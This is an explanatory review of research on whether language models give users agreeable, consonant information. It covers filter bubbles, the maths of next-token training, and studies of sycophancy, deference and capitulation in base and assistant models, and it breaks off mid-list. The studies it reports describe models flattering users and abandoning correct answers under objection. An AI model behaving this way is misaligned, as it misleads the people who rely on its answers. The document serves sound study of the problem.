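# Do language models tell people what they already believe? Next-token prediction, agreeable answers and information diversity

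## The two claims and the terms they rest on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do newer search tools that answer questions with a written paragraph instead of a list of links. People ask both about contested issues, such as whether a government should provide universal health care or forgive student debt, and many already have an opinion. Researchers call information that agrees with a person's opinion *consonant* and information that goes against it *dissonant*. For two decades they have asked whether online technology gives people too much consonant information. Language models raise the question again because a system that writes its own answers can slant them in ways that a list of links cannot.

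*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) offered two opposing conjectures about the direction of the tilt.

### The wording and standing of the conjectures

One claim, the agreement conjecture, is based on how language models learn. They are "next token predictors" optimized for expected outputs, so they could "potentially be more inclined to provide consonant information" than the algorithms behind older information systems. The other claim, the summary conjecture, is based on the models' ability to summarize many documents. A reader given a list of links may open mostly those that seem likely to agree with them, which is called *document-selection bias*. A model that summarizes all the documents in one text removes that choice, which is why Sharma and colleagues wrote that it "may help expose people to diverse information."

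The words "potentially" and "may" mark both claims as conjectures. Both appear in the paper's introduction, a few lines apart and without citations, as reasons for running the study rather than results of it. The experiments compared searching with a chatbot to searching with a conventional engine, and the researchers either instructed the chatbot to stay neutral or deliberately gave it a slant. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model without such instructions would side with its user. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged this among the paper's limitations, writing that without the balancing instructions, models might give "more catering responses". The summary conjecture appears once more, where the team sets out its hypotheses, as a reason why its prediction that chatbots would make searching more one-sided might fail.

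Press coverage presented the agreement conjecture as a finding. For example, The Star's *AI echo chambers* (May 2024) stated that chatbots are "increasingly inclined to echo the views of people who use them".

The two conjectures could both be true because they make different comparisons. The agreement conjecture compares a language model with an older algorithm, while the summary conjecture compares reading a summary with choosing which articles to open. A summary might draw on articles its reader would have skipped and still favor the reader's views, and the net effect would then depend on which influence is larger. A model learns to produce text that is "expected" given the text before it, but the agreement conjecture also requires that this text be what the person asking hopes to hear.

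### Selective exposure and the worry about filter bubbles

*Selective exposure* is the tendency to seek information that agrees with one's beliefs and avoid information that conflicts with them. *Confirmation bias* is a wider term that also covers giving more weight to information that agrees. The usual explanation for both is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, which people reduce by avoiding whatever would provoke it. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* (Wimmer, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether stories strengthen selective exposure. Participants stated their attitude towards refugees and chose a text about migration, and the researchers checked whether the choice matched the attitude. The first experiment, with 548 people, suggested that stories do strengthen selective exposure, but the second,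 with 1,023, did not support this.

Dissonance may not be the main driver of selective exposure. The theory implies that people with the firmest beliefs have the most to avoid, but a German study, *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, found no general link between the strength of people's ideology and their selective exposure. People also have more than one motive when they search. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility*, which reports a trial on antidepressants and psychotherapy, draws on a meta-analysis that separates *defence motivation*, the wish to keep one's view, from *accuracy motivation*, the wish to get the facts right even when they are unwelcome. Someone choosing a treatment may well be motivated by accuracy.

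Before chatbots, the fear centred on ranking algorithms. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term *filter bubble* in 2011 for the separate universe of information he thought personalised search results and news feeds would produce for each user. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* defines an *echo chamber* more broadly, as an enclosed media space that amplifies messages and shields them from rebuttal, whatever its cause, including people's own choices. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that algorithms create.

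Fewer people are in echo chambers than was feared. Studies in the UK put between six and eight per cent of the public in politically partisan online news echo chambers, according to the Reuters Institute. A web-tracking study in Israel found about three per cent. In a survey of seven countries, only the United States had more than a tenth of respondents relying solely on partisan sources, and in all seven, far more people regularly read no online news at all. Search engines and social media generally led to slightly more varied news use, the opposite of what Pariser predicted. Nyhan, in *Debunking “echo chamber” hype*, similarly concluded from American evidence that at most a minority of the public has such a one-sided news diet.

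These results concern links and feeds, so they cannot establish what chatbots do. They do show that a mechanism can sound compelling and still have a small effect, or the opposite of the expected one. Definitions matter too. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, 2024) examined how studies defined and measured echo chambers to find out why they disagree about whether echo chambers exist.

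### From text predictor to search assistant

A language model predicts text in small pieces called *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A *base model* has so far been trained only to predict the next token of text, most of it from the web.

A base model continues text, so it might follow a question with an answer, or with three more questions in the same style. Developers change this with *instruction tuning*, which is further training on example requests and replies. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this teaches the model to respond to a request "rather than just continuing text". *Preference training* then makes the model more likely to give replies that people, or a model of their judgements,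 prefer. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes the typical example used in this training as a request, a preferred reply and a rejected one.

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system fetches passages relevant to the user's question from a collection of documents and places them in the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Answer engines* are search services that work this way and return a written answer, usually with citations.

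The agreement conjecture refers only to next-token prediction, but the chatbots people use have also been through the later stages of training. If a chatbot tends to agree with its user, that tendency could come from the original text, the example replies, or the preferences of the people who judged between answers, and each source would need a different remedy.

### Three meanings of "agreeable"

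Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether the government should forgive student debt. One has made clear that she is in favour, the other that he is against. An "agreeable" chatbot could treat them in three different ways.

It could **side with each of them**, giving her the case for forgiveness and him the case against. Researchers usually discuss this as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user whether or not the user is right. *Deference* is the movement of an answer towards a view stated in the prompt, and *capitulation* is giving up an answer already stated because the user objects. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition for factual questions. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the true answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when *y* = *c* although *c* ≠ *y\**, as when a user believes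 that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5. The researchers counted only questions that the model gets right when nobody states an opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. When the user's claim is correct, a matching answer is genuine agreement. The question of whether to forgive student debt has no *y\**, so a test for siding there has to compare what the model tells people who hold opposite views.

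The chatbot could instead give both people **the most typical answer**, the one its training makes most probable regardless of who asks. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes this as a concentration of probability on "the most common or prototypical responses" at the expense of rarer but equally valid ones, and cites work in which models answered survey questions on politics and morality with almost no variation. Such an answer looks like siding to a user with mainstream views but is dissonant to someone with unusual ones. A tester who recruited only mainstream users could easily mistake the typical answer for siding.

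Or it could **please both of them in tone**, complimenting their thoughtful questions before giving evidence that neither will like. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can disagree while praising too much, or agree without any praise. Their measure estimates how much praise a remark deserves, given its quality and the speaker's likely ability, and counts only the excess. By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9 per cent of its replies on moral reasoning and 1.3 per cent of those on economics test questions. A "sycophancy" figure that mixes praise with agreement could therefore vary widely by topic while showing little about whether the model agrees with the user.

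Siding and praising also appear to be separate inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activations of several models, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next token, and found distinct directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), but their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. When the researchers shifted the activations along one direction, the matching behaviour changed and the others hardly did. Most of this evidence comes from arithmetic and simple facts, though the separation also held in freer conversations over several turns.

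An experiment on agreement should therefore keep tone constant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does this by giving three chatbots identical instructions about tone, formatting and style. One chatbot affirms the user's views, one stays impartial and one challenges them.

### Three levels of information diversity

*Information diversity* is the range of distinct views, claims or sources that people encounter. The term is too vague to be of much use unless it specifies where that range is measured. Within **one answer**, it is the number of different positions or sources in the text. Within **one person's search**, it is the range across everything that person reads, including follow-up answers and any links they open. Across **a population**, it depends on how much the information people encounter differs from one person to the next.

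The variety each person sees and the variety the whole population sees can move in opposite directions. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019), a survey of systems that suggest items such as films and products, gives the simple example of a system that recommends the same five very different items to everybody. Each list is varied, but the population as a whole sees only five items. A chatbot that gave every user the same balanced summary of the student debt debate would have the same effect.

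Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, turned the distinction into arithmetic. They place each item a user consumes on a line. For user *j*, the average position is μ<sub>j</sub> and the spread around it is the variance σ<sub>j</sub>². Then

filter bubble effect = (variance of μ<sub>j</sub> across users) ÷ (average of σ<sub>j</sub>² over users).

Two readers each read two articles, scored from −1 (against) to +1 (for). If one reads two articles at −1 and the other reads two at +1, their averages are far apart and neither reader's articles vary, so the filter bubble is as strong as it can be. If each reads one article from either end, their averages are the same and the effect is zero. If both read only articles at 0, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero and the formula gives no answer, even though neither reader has seen a range of positions.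 This sameness is called *homogenisation*, and it needs its own measure, which Anwar and colleagues also supply. In their simulations, recommendations based on past behaviour weakened filter bubbles mainly by drawing users towards the same popular items, while each user's own consumption became hardly more varied.

The meanings of "agreeable" correspond to these levels. A model that sides with its users would narrow each person's search but preserve the differences between people, as in a filter bubble. If a model instead favours typical answers, people would become more alike. On this second possibility, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) discusses *knowledge collapse*, the shrinking of what a society knows to an ever narrower set of ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that individual models repeat themselves and that different models resemble one another. *How Strong Is the Evidence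 for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that similarity is comparative, so nobody can call a set of answers homogeneous without a baseline, ideally a matched set written by people.

### Where agreement could enter

A lean towards consonant information could arise or disappear at six points between a model's training and what a society knows. Training may reward agreement. The user's question may carry an opinion for the model to follow. A search system, or a reader choosing what to click, may favour sources on one side. The summary may leave out dissonant material that the search had found. The reader may ask only for the case in favour, and then even a fair summary of each answer's sources will not give a balanced view. Finally, across the public, millions of people may all read the same answer, even if that answer includes varied views.

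## What next-token training rewards

Developers train a base model through a very large number of small corrections. The model receives the start of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I wrote a", after which "letter" or "book" should get a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the word that followed in the passage would get a higher probability next time. At this stage, training scores predictions only against what somebody wrote, not on whether the continuation is helpful or pleasant.

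### The loss and its lowest point

The corrections are meant to reduce a *loss*, a penalty for poor prediction. If the model gave probability *q* to the token that came next, the penalty is −log *q*. This is zero when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

The same words can have many continuations. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of cases in which continuation *x* follows, and *q*(*x*) the probability the model gives it. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy*:

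H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

Adding and subtracting Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) splits this into two parts:

H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

The first part is the *entropy* of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is and is the same for every model. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities *q* are from the true probabilities *p*. The divergence can't be negative. Its negative is the sum of *p* log(*q*/*p*), and since log *t* is never more than *t* − 1, that sum is at most the sum of (*q* − *p*), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p* everywhere, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution of continuations.

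Suppose the training text contains many posts giving an opinion on student debt, each followed by a one-word reply, and 60 per cent of the replies agree with the post. The ideal predictor gives agreement a probability of 0.6, so it agrees 60 per cent of the time, and its average loss is 0.673, using natural logarithms. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces the loss on agreeing replies but increases it so much on disagreeing ones that the average rises to 0.984. A model that gives agreement a probability of 1 has an infinite loss.

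### From probabilities to a reply

A chatbot usually uses these probabilities to draw each token at random. A setting called *temperature* (*T*) controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, each probability is squared, so the chance of agreement in the example rises from 60 per cent to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the model in the example agrees every time.

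| Replies in the text that agree | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

A low temperature makes the majority reply even more common. If most replies in the text disagree, the model will disagree even more often. The percentages are exact only for one-token replies, because in longer replies the software applies the temperature at every token.

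Temperature also affects what a test can show. At zero, a model that assigns agreement a probability of 51 per cent gives the same answers as one that assigns it 99 per cent. McCoy and colleagues ran their models at zero, while Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used a temperature of 1.

### Two senses of "expected"

The agreement conjecture of Sharma and colleagues relies on two meanings of "expected". It is about text that the user *wants*, but the loss rewards text that is *probable* given the words before it.

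The most probable reply can differ from the one a person wants to hear. Suppose someone posts on a small-business forum that he is leaving his job to open a tea shop. He hopes for congratulations, but the most probable reply may well be a warning about rent. Oleg Urminsky, who studies how people search for information, uses a tea shop as an example in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026). He says that a language model, at its core, predicts what text would suit the conversation, and that "what people want to hear" enters later, with preference training.

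Next-token training could still produce agreement, but only if replies in the training text tend to agree with the opinions they follow. Let *a* be the share of replies to posts for debt forgiveness that are also for it, and *b* the share of replies to posts against it that are also against it. An ideal predictor argues for forgiveness with probability *a* when the user is in favour and 1 − *b* when the user is opposed. The difference between these probabilities, *a* + *b* − 1, is the deference that the text alone would produce.

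If both shares are 60 per cent, the user's opinion moves the answer by 20 percentage points. If both are 50 per cent, it has no effect. It also has no effect if *a* is 80 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent. The model then agrees with supporters of forgiveness four times out of five, but only because it favours forgiveness that often whoever is asking.

### Whether text tends to agree with what came before

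One reason to expect a language model to agree with its user is that a text with a slant usually keeps it. A columnist who calls debt forgiveness a matter of fairness in the first paragraph is unlikely to attack it in the third, so a model that predicts columns well has to continue the slant. Urminsky makes a similar point about the tea shop. A request for five reasons why the shop will use up someone's retirement savings resembles different web pages than a cheerful question about opening one does, so different text is likely to follow.

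A model also predicts better if it can infer what kind of text it is reading and who might have written it. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) offers some evidence that models do this. It argues that a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text, should contain the information from the text so far that helps predict the rest, including information about the hidden source that generated it. In tests on artificial and natural text, the researchers could recover a document's mix of topics from its embeddings. These tests looked at topics rather than opinions, but a model that can infer that a passage is about education finance may also be able to infer that its author favours debt relief, and continue in that author's voice.

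Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, describes another route, which doesn't depend on voice. A model given a sum about apples whose answer is 12 will often answer 42 if the prompt also includes "The answer is 42". Arpit argues that next-token training itself encourages this, because it rewards using anything in the preceding text that correlates with the next token, whether or not it is a good reason for the answer.

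His formal argument uses a network of causes and effects in which the recorded values are sometimes wrong. Suppose a quantity should be 10, but the training data record it as −10 a quarter of the time, and later quantities are calculated from the recorded value. Arpit's models minimise squared error, for which the best prediction is an average, so a predictor given only the causes predicts 5. A predictor that is also given a later quantity can detect when the record is wrong and predict −10. The second predictor has the lower training loss but does worse when tested against the correct values. Arpit argues that a larger model or more data of the same kind can't fully remove this fault, because it lies in what the training rewards.

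A user's suggested answer corresponds to the later quantity. In ordinary text, people who state the answer to a sum are probably right more often than not, so using their answer lowers the loss. A model could therefore learn to defer to users without being rewarded for pleasing them. The evidence is limited, though, because the formal experiments used small models, of up to 85 million parameters, and squared error instead of cross-entropy. An irrelevant sentence about a brother's oranges also changed the answer to the apple sum, so part of the problem is distraction. And a stated opinion on student debt doesn't inform a model in the same way as a hint about a sum, which has a right answer.

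There are also good reasons to expect less agreement. The columnist is continuing her own text, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from a second speaker, and second speakers often disagree. Debate transcripts alternate between opposing sides, comment threads are full of rebuttals, and people on question-and-answer sites correct mistaken premises. Readers who agree with a post may also have less reason to reply, which would leave objectors overrepresented in the text.

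Both patterns surely exist, and a model that infers the setting would reproduce each in its place. Suppose half of all opinionated posts appear in like-minded groups, where 90 per cent of replies agree, and half in mixed forums, where 30 per cent do, so that 60 per cent of replies agree overall. If the wording of a post makes it 90 per cent likely that it comes from a like-minded group, the ideal predictor agrees 84 per cent of the time. If the wording makes that only 10 per cent likely, it agrees 36 per cent of the time. The same model could therefore agree with one user and argue with another who holds the same opinion, depending on which setting each prompt resembles. An example like this can't show which pattern prevails in real training text; that takes measurements on base models.

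### Evidence that models favour probable text

There is much better evidence for a different effect of next-token training. McCoy and colleagues asked how this training would affect a model's behavior on other tasks. Most of their eleven tasks have a single right answer that a simple procedure will find. Examples are reversing a list of words and decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. How common the answer is in English text should not affect a model's accuracy on these tasks.

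They predicted that it would, using Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how probable the output is in text generally. Only one sentence fits a given cipher, so the first factor would settle the answer if the model estimated fit perfectly. Because its estimate is imperfect, several sentences remain plausible, and the second factor gives the more ordinary ones an advantage.

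The results matched the prediction. GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. For swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, they were 83 and 2 per cent. Some of GPT-4's wrong answers were also more probable sentences than the correct ones. One coded message said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". With a rarer cipher, it once produced "To be or not to be" in place of a sentence about a university professor.

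McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, and they accept that better prompting raises accuracy. They did not compare models with and without next-token training, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further as assistants. Their argument that next-token prediction is the cause therefore depends on how well it predicted the pattern of errors. They add that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be similarly sensitive to probability.

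Newer models make fewer of these errors, especially when they reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step. It did far better on unusual tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high level of reasoning. That experiment did not vary how probable the answers were, but it suggests that answer probability can have little effect on accuracy in simple tasks when models reason.

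Familiar text still strongly influences models' answers when they don't use reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. With extended reasoning off, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9 per cent of the originals correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered versions, answering 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent of the originals. The more closely a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

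*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports the same kind of mistake with the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant has better odds after switching doors. The researchers changed the puzzle so that switching was wrong, and several models still recommended switching.

These experiments are about typicality, and nobody in them holds an opinion for the model to agree with. In the riddles, the familiar version even drew models away from what the user had written. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven effects that it traces to how language models are built and trained. They include sensitivity to wording and the reproduction of social biases, but not agreement with the user.

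Bayes' rule shows how typicality and siding can combine. It weights each output by its fit with the input and by its general probability. A user's opinion is part of the input, so it can affect only the fit; the general probability is the same for everyone. Suppose a post supporting some claim is one and a half times as likely to appear before a supportive reply as before a hostile one. If replies in general divide evenly on the claim, a supporter gets agreement 60 per cent of the time, the original figure. If only 5 per cent of replies in general support the claim, the same influence raises agreement with a supporter to just 7 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the more probable reply, so a supporter would always get agreement in the first case and never in the second.

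## Whether models agree with users before they are trained as assistants

Some developers publish their base models, and a few also publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to test whether models agree with users before they are trained as assistants. If the agreement conjecture is right that next-token training makes models side with their users, base models should already do so.

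### Early results that conflicted

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large test in 2022. In each prompt, a user gave a short biography that revealed their views, then asked a multiple-choice question. The questions, about politics, philosophy and language-processing research, had no correct answer, so the researchers counted how often the model's answer matched the user's views. With two options, a model unaffected by the biography would match about half the time. Large base models matched far more often, and preference training had little effect on the rate. Perez and colleagues thought this might be expected, because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views, such as those on Reddit.

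Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Google's PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. The share of answers that matched the user's view rose by 19.8 per cent from the base model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0 per cent from there to the one with 540 billion. When the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt, the models no longer favoured the answers matching it. The researchers found no clear reason why size mattered, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. If so, a small model's low score could be due more to poor comprehension than to independence from the user's view.

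In 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's models on the questions about language-processing research and got a different result. The base models agreed with the user at close to the rate expected by chance, whatever their size, and only some later models with instruction tuning clearly agreed with the user. Changing the scoring method or the last words of the prompt made little difference. In one respect this result is less surprising than the earlier one, because the prompts contained no information about the assistant's own views, so a good predictor had little reason to be confident that the assistant would agree.

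Newer base models behave more like those of Anthropic and Google. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three newer models matched the user's opinion about 72 per cent of the time on the same three topics. If that rate holds for people on both sides of a question, the user's opinion shifts the chance of a given answer by 44 percentage points, from 28 to 72 per cent. That is a large effect, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's models showed almost none. Outsiders could not inspect the training text of the 2022 and 2023 models, so they could not check whether it differed in some relevant way.

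### A suggestion's push and an answer's lead

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it outweighs the model's preference for its original answer. A low count could therefore mean either that the suggestions had little influence or that the model strongly preferred its original answers.

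The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five *lineages*, each consisting of a base model and the versions that developers trained from it. Two lineages share a base, so the study includes four base models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets. Each question appeared once on its own and once below a line such as "I think the answer is B". Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter as the next token. They focused on cases where the model answered correctly without a suggestion and the suggestion named a wrong option.

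Let *â* be the model's own answer and *x* the option in the suggestion. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probabilities without the suggestion and *p* the probabilities with it. Then

gap<sub>0</sub> = log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*â*) − log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

gap = log *p*(*â*) − log *p*(*x*)

push = gap<sub>0</sub> − gap

The first gap is the answer's lead before the suggestion, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A *flip* happens when *x* becomes the model's most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original lead.

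Suppose the correct answer is C and the user suggests B. Before the suggestion, a base model might give C a probability of 60 per cent and B 10 per cent, while an assistant trained from it might give C 96 per cent and B 1 per cent. Suppose also that the suggestion multiplies the odds of B against C by eight in both models, which adds log 8, or about 2.08, to the log odds.

| | C and B before | Lead before | C and B after | Lead after | Push | Answer |
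|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60%, 10% | 1.79 | 35%, 47% | −0.29 | 2.08 | flips to B |
| Assistant | 96%, 1% | 4.56 | 90%, 7% | 2.48 | 2.08 | stays at C |

Anyone who counted only the changed answers would conclude that the assistant had resisted the suggestion, although it moved both models equally.

In the experiment, post-training (everything developers do after the base model) made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed much less. When a suggestion came before the question, the released models changed fewer answers than their base models, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as much. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) splits flips in the same way for 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. It also finds that instruction-tuned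 models differ from base models mainly by having a larger lead.

### What base models defer to

All four base models in the study by Yao and colleagues deferred to claims in the prompt, but much of the effect came from merely naming an option. The line "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. A letter that has just appeared in the text becomes more likely to appear again, regardless of who mentioned it or why. The effect may nearly disappear when no answer is named. When De Marez and colleagues told models only that the user was, say, a professor or a child, fewer than 1 per cent of answers flipped.

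The source of a claim also affected the base models' answers, though not by much. A professor's statement or the user's own opinion shifted the answers about one unit further than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as the bare mention. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion, such as a professor against this stranger, and checked whether each came out the same way in the base model and the released one. Across all lineages and question sets, 196 of 200 did. In three of the base models' families, post-training widened the differences, so that a professor's statement or the user's opinion shifted answers two to four units more than a bare mention.

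These results fit the idea that base models treat a stated answer as a clue. If they deferred in order to please the user, an absent professor should have influenced them less. The user's advantage over the professor also shrank in larger base models, from 0.75 units in the 8-billion version of Llama 3.1 to 0.13 in the 70-billion version. In Qwen2.5 it reversed in the professor's favor. Arpit's account of next-token training would produce this kind of deference. For opinions on issues such as student debt, the conversations between like-minded people that Perez and colleagues mention seem a better explanation.

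One large study found hardly any deference in most base models. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared five base models with their assistant versions. They added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, including a user's wrong suggestion, an irrelevant fact and worked examples with wrong answers. Four of the base models changed their answers between 0.2 and 4 per cent as often as their assistant versions did. Llama 3.1 changed its answer 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as an assistant.

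Separating push from lead doesn't seem to explain this difference, though Yao and colleagues say it reconciles the two studies. A larger lead should make assistants flip less often, but Gupta and colleagues saw them flip far more often. The two studies even share four base models. The chat format is an unlikely cause, because Yao and colleagues got similar pushes from their base models with and without it. Other features of the prompts, such as the wording of the cues, may be responsible, but neither team tried the other's prompts.

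Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the base models, and what they found slightly narrows the gap between the results. They used a classifier to predict, from a base model's activations, which questions its assistant version would change its answer to. When the prompt contained a user's suggestion, the classifier scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the suggestion, it scored 0.54. Five other kinds of cue improved the score by only 0.03 on average. A user's suggestion therefore left a trace in these base models' activations even though it rarely changed their answers.

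### Holding an answer when the user objects

Yao and colleagues tested how models respond when a user objects to an answer they have already given. The user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. The researchers could measure only three of the four base models because the fourth stopped replying with a letter. They sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the model's original lead, then counted how often each model gave up a correct answer.

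The base models mostly kept their answers. They gave up almost none in their firmest fifth and at most 20 per cent in any other, except for Qwen2.5, which gave up more in its two least firm fifths. Every post-trained model gave up its answers more often than its base model did at every level of firmness. The released models gave up more than half of the answers in their least firm fifth, and between 6 and 52 per cent in their firmest. The exception was a question set with only two options, where the base models kept fewer of their answers.

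Naming an alternative also affected base models here. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the Llama 3.1 base model changed its answer on about half the questions, however firm its first answer had been. Mistral's base model changed some of its less firm answers but none of its firmest. The post-trained models followed this reply on 61 to 100 per cent of questions, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. Base models may keep their answers after a bare objection partly because it gives them no new answer to repeat.

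Other researchers have found more capitulation in base models. Yao and colleagues cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested also gave up many correct answers, though those models wrote free-form answers and faced a series of rebuttals, some with arguments and citations. Later training can raise capitulation sharply. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that it rose from 12 to 32 per cent during preference training of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

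### When yielding begins

Finding out when a tendency started requires testing models during training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, the next-token stage that produces a base model. Their main test uses 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers write the assistant's first verdict so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without giving a view, as in "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. Finally, the researchers measure the probability the model gives to each of the two possible verdicts. They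 run every account with each first verdict, so the results don't depend on which one is right.

Let *P*(*r*, *u*) be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" after first verdict *r* and user opinion *u*, where each can be "wrong" (W) or "acceptable" (A). Huang and Cai measure deference as

δ = ¼ [*P*(W, W) + *P*(A, W) − *P*(W, A) − *P*(A, A)]

δ is half the average change in the probability of "wrong" when the user's opinion switches sides. For the OLMo-3 base model with 7 billion parameters, δ is 0.42, so switching the user's opinion moves that probability by 84 percentage points on average.

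Their measure of capitulation is the extra chance that the model drops its first verdict under opposition:

*S* = flip rate after an opposing opinion or challenge − flip rate after the neutral remark

The second term is necessary because a partly trained model often changes its verdict even after a neutral remark. OLMo-3 did so 46 per cent of the time at the end of its first stage of pretraining.

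Most lineages already yielded to users before post-training, but they began at different times:

- **K2-Horizon**, with 3.7 billion parameters, deferred and capitulated at the first checkpoint the researchers could measure. Neither tendency rose or fell steadily over the next 52.
- **OLMo-3**, with 7 billion parameters, changed abruptly in *mid-training*, a later part of pretraining that uses a more selective mix of text. The mix included examples of instructions and replies. Within 2,000 training steps, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59.
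- **Apertus**, an open Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining. Instruction tuning then raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

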